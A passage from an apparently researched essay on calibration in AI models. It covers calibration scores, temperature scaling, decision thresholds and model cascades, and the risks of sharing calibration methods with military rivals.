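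The Brier score does not depend on accuracy alone. A volunteer who answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost equal to that of the best models. Stating a confidence of 0.705 every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer evidently knew which answers were guesses.

### Harder tests and newer models

The correlation is weak on MMLU but stronger on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The August 2025 leaderboard on Scale AI's page for that test lists 33 models, with each model's accuracy on 2,500 very difficult questions and the RMS calibration error of its stated confidence. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and calibration error is about −0.74, so more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. With the sign flipped, as Ren and colleagues do, the correlation is about 74%, which is higher than the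 average correlation between two capability tests.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this. Each question had to stump several leading models before it could be submitted, and the listed models answered only 3% to 25% of them correctly. If every model stated a confidence of 0.9, calibration error would fall from 87 to 65 points over that range only because accuracy rose.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar pattern within individual reasoning models. Each model's ECE tended to be higher on tests where its accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that stated the same high confidence on every test would have a correlation of exactly −1.

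On Humanity's Last Exam, models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. One model answered 21.6% of the questions correctly and had an RMS calibration error of 72 percentage points, while another answered 20.3% correctly and had an error of 34. RMS calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second model's average confidence was at most 54%.

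Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration on easy questions. Scale AI tested four OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems, and all four answered 96% to 97% correctly. Three of them stated an average confidence of 99% or 100% and had calibration errors of 3 or 4 points. The fourth, o3, stated an average confidence of 84% and had an error of 24 points. It was badly underconfident on this test, though its lower confidence would have helped on a hard one.

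According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index includes miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam as one of its six tests. Several of Ren's co-authors work at the Center. By their own 40% threshold, this test tracked capability too closely among mid-2025 models to serve as a separate measure of safety.

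Tests of 2026 models have had mixed results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether vision models could tell real portraits from AI-generated ones, and found that most models available in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, added in July, was one of the two most accurate models by Brier score, and its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

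On questions that required searching through evidence, however, the same model gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more and was right much less often than that. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counted 167 wrong answers by models from six laboratories on this test. The models stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of them and below 50 for only 15. GPT-5.6 Sol's good result on portraits therefore depended on the task as well as the model.

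The strongest sign of a trend comes from Claude models. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 language models with Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. On 15 labelling tasks, Jev's median ECE was 0.157, lower than for 16 of the language models. The three with lower values were Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). All three were scored on confidence they stated in words or numbers, which earlier work had found to be systematically too high.

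*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed before attempting each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, an older set, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC also seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend, although several had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

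Model size has no reliable effect on calibration either. In a comparison of 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC, but the gains levelled off, and Qwen3 8B was competitive with versions two to four times its size. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested models on predicting which item a person in Luxembourg would like next. Moving from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion raised accuracy from 49.1% to 53.6%, but also raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.200. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the semantic confidence of both small and large base models was well calibrated when they answered directly. Among image classifiers, however, Minderer and colleagues found that larger models in most families were better calibrated under distribution shift.

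Across models, how strongly calibration correlates with capability depends on the kind of confidence measured and on the test. The correlation is weakest for the probabilities models assign to answer letters on a test of medium difficulty, and strong for stated confidence on a test so hard that almost all of the models' answers are wrong. Neither correlation shows what would happen to one model's accuracy if its calibration changed, because correlations across models also reflect how different companies chose to train them.

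### Changing confidence without changing answers

For temperature scaling, a short proof gives the answer. Take any two options $i$ and $j$ of the same question. At temperature $T$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}.$$

Since $T$ is positive, the ratio is above 1 exactly when $z_i > z_j$, so the temperature does not affect which of the two options is more probable. This is true of every pair, so the order of the options, including which one is at the top, stays the same. Accuracy is therefore identical on every test, and a capabilities score computed from accuracies does not change.

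The proof also holds for written text if the model always picks its most probable next token. Temperature does not change which token is most probable, so the model writes the same text at any temperature. The proof fails for random sampling because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. A developer who samples answers can avoid this by generating them at the usual temperature and using the fitted temperature only to calculate confidence.

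Temperature scaling can still change which *questions* a model is most confident about. With two options it cannot, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more options, two questions can swap places:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
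| 2, 1, −10 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top option and the next one. That gap is only 1 in the second question, so the model is less confident there. At a high temperature, gaps of 1 and 2 both have little effect, and confidence depends more on how many other options are close to the top one. The first question has two and the second has one, because an option 12 below the top remains unlikely, so the model is less confident on the first question. The two confidences cross at a temperature of about 1.44.

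Temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC. If a hospital sends a physician the tenth of scans on which a classifier is least confident, fitting a temperature may change which scans the physician sees, even though it doesn't change the classifier's reading of any scan.

Other methods of correcting calibration may change the model's answers. If two options have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, adding an offset of 0.2 to the second makes it the model's answer. Matrix scaling can make such changes, and it lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in another. Retraining changes the weights themselves, and retraining methods have both raised and lowered accuracy.

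Further fine-tuning can also spoil an old correction while most of the capability stays, as it did in the experiments on coverage.

### Where the separation ends

Temperature scaling can do little for a model whose confidence contains little information. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) fitted temperatures to models that make automatic yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions. Calibration error fell for nearly every model and task, but on the social-science tasks it stayed between 0.031 and 0.105 for the specialised decision models, and several of the fitted temperatures were the highest the procedure allowed. Temperatures that high make the probabilities nearly equal, so the confidence is closer to the model's actual accuracy but can't be used to find its mistakes.

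Identifying mistakes takes some knowledge of the subject. On two-option questions, a model that could identify all its mistakes could also correct them. If it got 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, for example, it could reverse its other 20 answers and get all 100 right. With more options, the link between identifying mistakes and answering correctly is weaker, because ruling out one answer leaves several others, but the model could at least try again.

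The calibration term is therefore the part of the Brier score that developers can change without affecting capability. Refinement and AUROC are much more closely tied to a model's knowledge. Some methods called "calibration" mainly improve these, including CAPO, which trains a model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues call this relative calibration, as distinct from absolute calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy. Methods called "calibration" therefore differ a good deal in how much they could improve capability.

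### What the owner of a model needs

Someone who wants to apply temperature scaling needs very little:

- the recipe, which has been public since 2017
- access to the logits of their own model
- labelled examples of the task, which the model has not trained on
- a fraction of a second of computing to fit one number.

The owner of a network can fit its temperature without getting weights, training data or test questions from anyone else, and without showing anyone the model or its outputs. The fitted temperature would be of no use to another developer, because it depends on the size of that network's logits.

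The useful advice one developer could give another is how to avoid known mistakes, such as testing on too few examples. Most of this advice is also public, and none of it would help a model write better code or identify more objects. Any argument that calibration by temperature scaling could be harmful has to be about what people can do with a model whose confidence they trust.

### The value of knowing when to act

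That case is a serious one. Suppose a system can act on its answer or do nothing. Acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and doing nothing gains 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a mistake costs four times as much as a success gains, the system should act only when it is more than 80% sure.

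Take a system that answers 1,000 two-option questions and is overconfident in a way that a temperature of 2 corrects exactly.

| Questions | Confidence | Confidence at $T = 2$ | Accuracy | Gain from acting on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 375 |
| 300 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −150 |
| 200 | 0.692 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −200 |

If the system acts on every question, it gains only 25. With its original confidence and a threshold of 0.8, it acts on the first 800 questions and gains 225. After temperature scaling, it acts on only the first 500 and gains 375, which is two thirds more, although its answers and its accuracy of 80.5% are unchanged.

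The same correction also helps the owner choose which questions to pass to another model. Suppose the owner can use a much more expensive model that is right 95% of the time on all three groups, and sends it every question on which the first model's confidence is below 0.8. Before the correction, 200 questions go to the expensive model and the two models together get 875 of the 1,000 right. Afterwards, 500 go to it and they get 950 right, as many as the expensive model would get if it answered all 1,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this kind of cascade as dependent on calibration, because an overconfident first model keeps hard cases that it should pass on, and an underconfident one passes on easy cases unnecessarily.

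However, the owner of the overconfident system could have got the same gains by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Temperature scaling did not change the order of these answers, so for any threshold applied after the correction, there is another that selects the same answers before it. The labelled examples needed to fit a temperature are also enough to find that threshold by trial. For a single, fixed decision, calibration therefore mostly saves the owner from having to search for the right threshold.

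An experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how much effect a change in caution alone can have. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining \$1 if it succeeded and losing \$1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every contract earned nothing on average.

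GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before, despite its failures, and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half, and its profits rose because it accepted only contracts to which it gave a higher probability of success than it had previously required. Its AUROC did not improve, and it was still not well calibrated, since it predicted success too often. A model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those earns 15 cents per contract offered, even if its programming does not improve.

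All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues conclude that AI agents' poor self-knowledge currently limits some of the risks they pose. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that could tell in advance which steps would fail would be more useful to an attacker.

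### Combining several models

Changing one threshold is not enough when a system must compare confidence from different sources. Suppose three models with independent errors answer a question with two options that are equally likely beforehand. One model answers A with a confidence of 0.99. The other two answer B, each with an accurate confidence of 0.75.

If the models' errors are independent, their odds multiply. If the first model's 0.99 is also accurate, the odds in favour of A are $99 / (3 \times 3) = 11$, so A is right with a probability of about 0.92. If the first model is right only 75% of the time when it states 0.99, the odds are $3 / 9$, and B is right with a probability of 0.75. The best joint answer therefore depends on whether the first model's confidence is accurate, so temperature scaling could make the group more accurate without changing any of the three individual answers.

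This seems to be the clearest way calibration adds something to capability. Real gains will usually be smaller than in the example, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. A calibrated probability is also more convenient than a tuned threshold when the stakes vary from case to case. An owner who knows that an answer is 90% likely to be right can weigh that against how serious a mistake would be in each case, without collecting new labels.

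CAPO's gain in choosing among several answers by the same model depends on ranking right answers above wrong ones, so it belongs with the improvements in AUROC.

### Sharing calibration methods with a rival

Governments have more reason to worry about usefulness when the other party is a military rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of cooperating on safety research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

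Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation easiest on verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system) and on writing down shared protocols and good practice, which mostly organizes existing knowledge. They consider joint evaluation harder, partly because some evaluation techniques raise a model's performance. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" began as an evaluation technique and is now part of how some models work.

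They do not assess calibration, but their criteria fit it fairly well. Temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged, so it cannot raise performance as a better prompt can. A written procedure for measuring calibration is close to a protocol. A joint exercise where two states test each other's models would carry all the risks of evaluation.

Their concern that safety research may make a system more suitable for deployment does apply directly, because that is the main effect of better calibration.

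RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) develops that concern by comparing safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which can let a driver go faster. More trustworthy AI is more likely to be used in important military and civilian systems, which could make China a stronger competitor. Safety technology could also encourage the use of systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, and their failures might start a crisis.

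The commentary's historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental launch would have harmed both countries. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

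Better calibration could both prevent accidents and make a weapon more effective. Consider a system that identifies aircraft and reports 95% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. If it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the rival state has as much reason to regret the error as the owner. But the correction that prevents this mistake would also help the owner choose real targets, and the calibration method can't be shared for only one of these purposes.

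RAND's fear of misplaced trust is also well founded here. An army would probably fit the temperature for its classifier on data from exercises. In a war, damaged sensors and unfamiliar equipment would cause distribution shift, and image classifiers tend to remain overconfident under shift even after temperature scaling. Officers who had learned to rely on the system's confidence score of 0.95 might then be worse off than officers who had never trusted it. A state that shares its calibration method has good reason to share evidence of the method's failures too.

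How much of this depends on sharing is a separate question. RAND considers the argument that Chinese researchers would discover most safety techniques anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. That reply is persuasive for an unpublished training method that makes a model much better at recognising its errors, but it has hardly any force for temperature scaling, which any military laboratory has been able to read about since 2017.

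Much of the wider knowledge about testing military AI is also publicly available. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) is a public review that surveys software, aviation, nuclear energy, medicine, finance and autonomous driving for useful methods.

### Methods, data and models

The risk depends heavily on what changes hands.

| What one state gives | What the other gains | What the giver reveals |
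|---|---|---|
| The recipe for temperature scaling | Nothing that is not already public | Nothing |
| A procedure for testing calibration | A better idea of when to trust its own systems | The standard the giver thinks adequate |
| A fitted temperature | Nothing it can use on its own models | Roughly how overconfident one model was |
| Calibration results for a system in use | Knowledge of where that system is unreliable | A weakness an enemy could exploit |
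| Labelled test data | Material for testing, correcting and training its own models | The sensors, targets and conditions the giver cares about |
| A calibrated model | Everything the model can do | Most of what there is to hide |

The first two rows resemble a proposal in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop on reducing mistrust between states. The proposal suggests that states could describe how they check that AI systems are safe instead of describing the systems themselves. They could publish minimum performance standards or name the officials who must approve a system. Some participants in this debate imagine allies and adversaries developing basic tests together.

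A state might announce that it deploys a recognition system only after the system's confidence has matched its accuracy to within 5 points on several thousand cases from each kind of weather and sensor. The announcement would contain no images and no model, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and a rival might reasonably doubt it.

Sharing test data would make the claim easier to check, but a rival that received labelled images of military targets could do more than fit a temperature. It could also train on the images and, with enough of them, make its models more accurate. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure environments in which one party can run a test without seeing the other's data. Such an environment might let two states compare calibration results without revealing their test questions or models, although they would still have to agree on who builds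 it.
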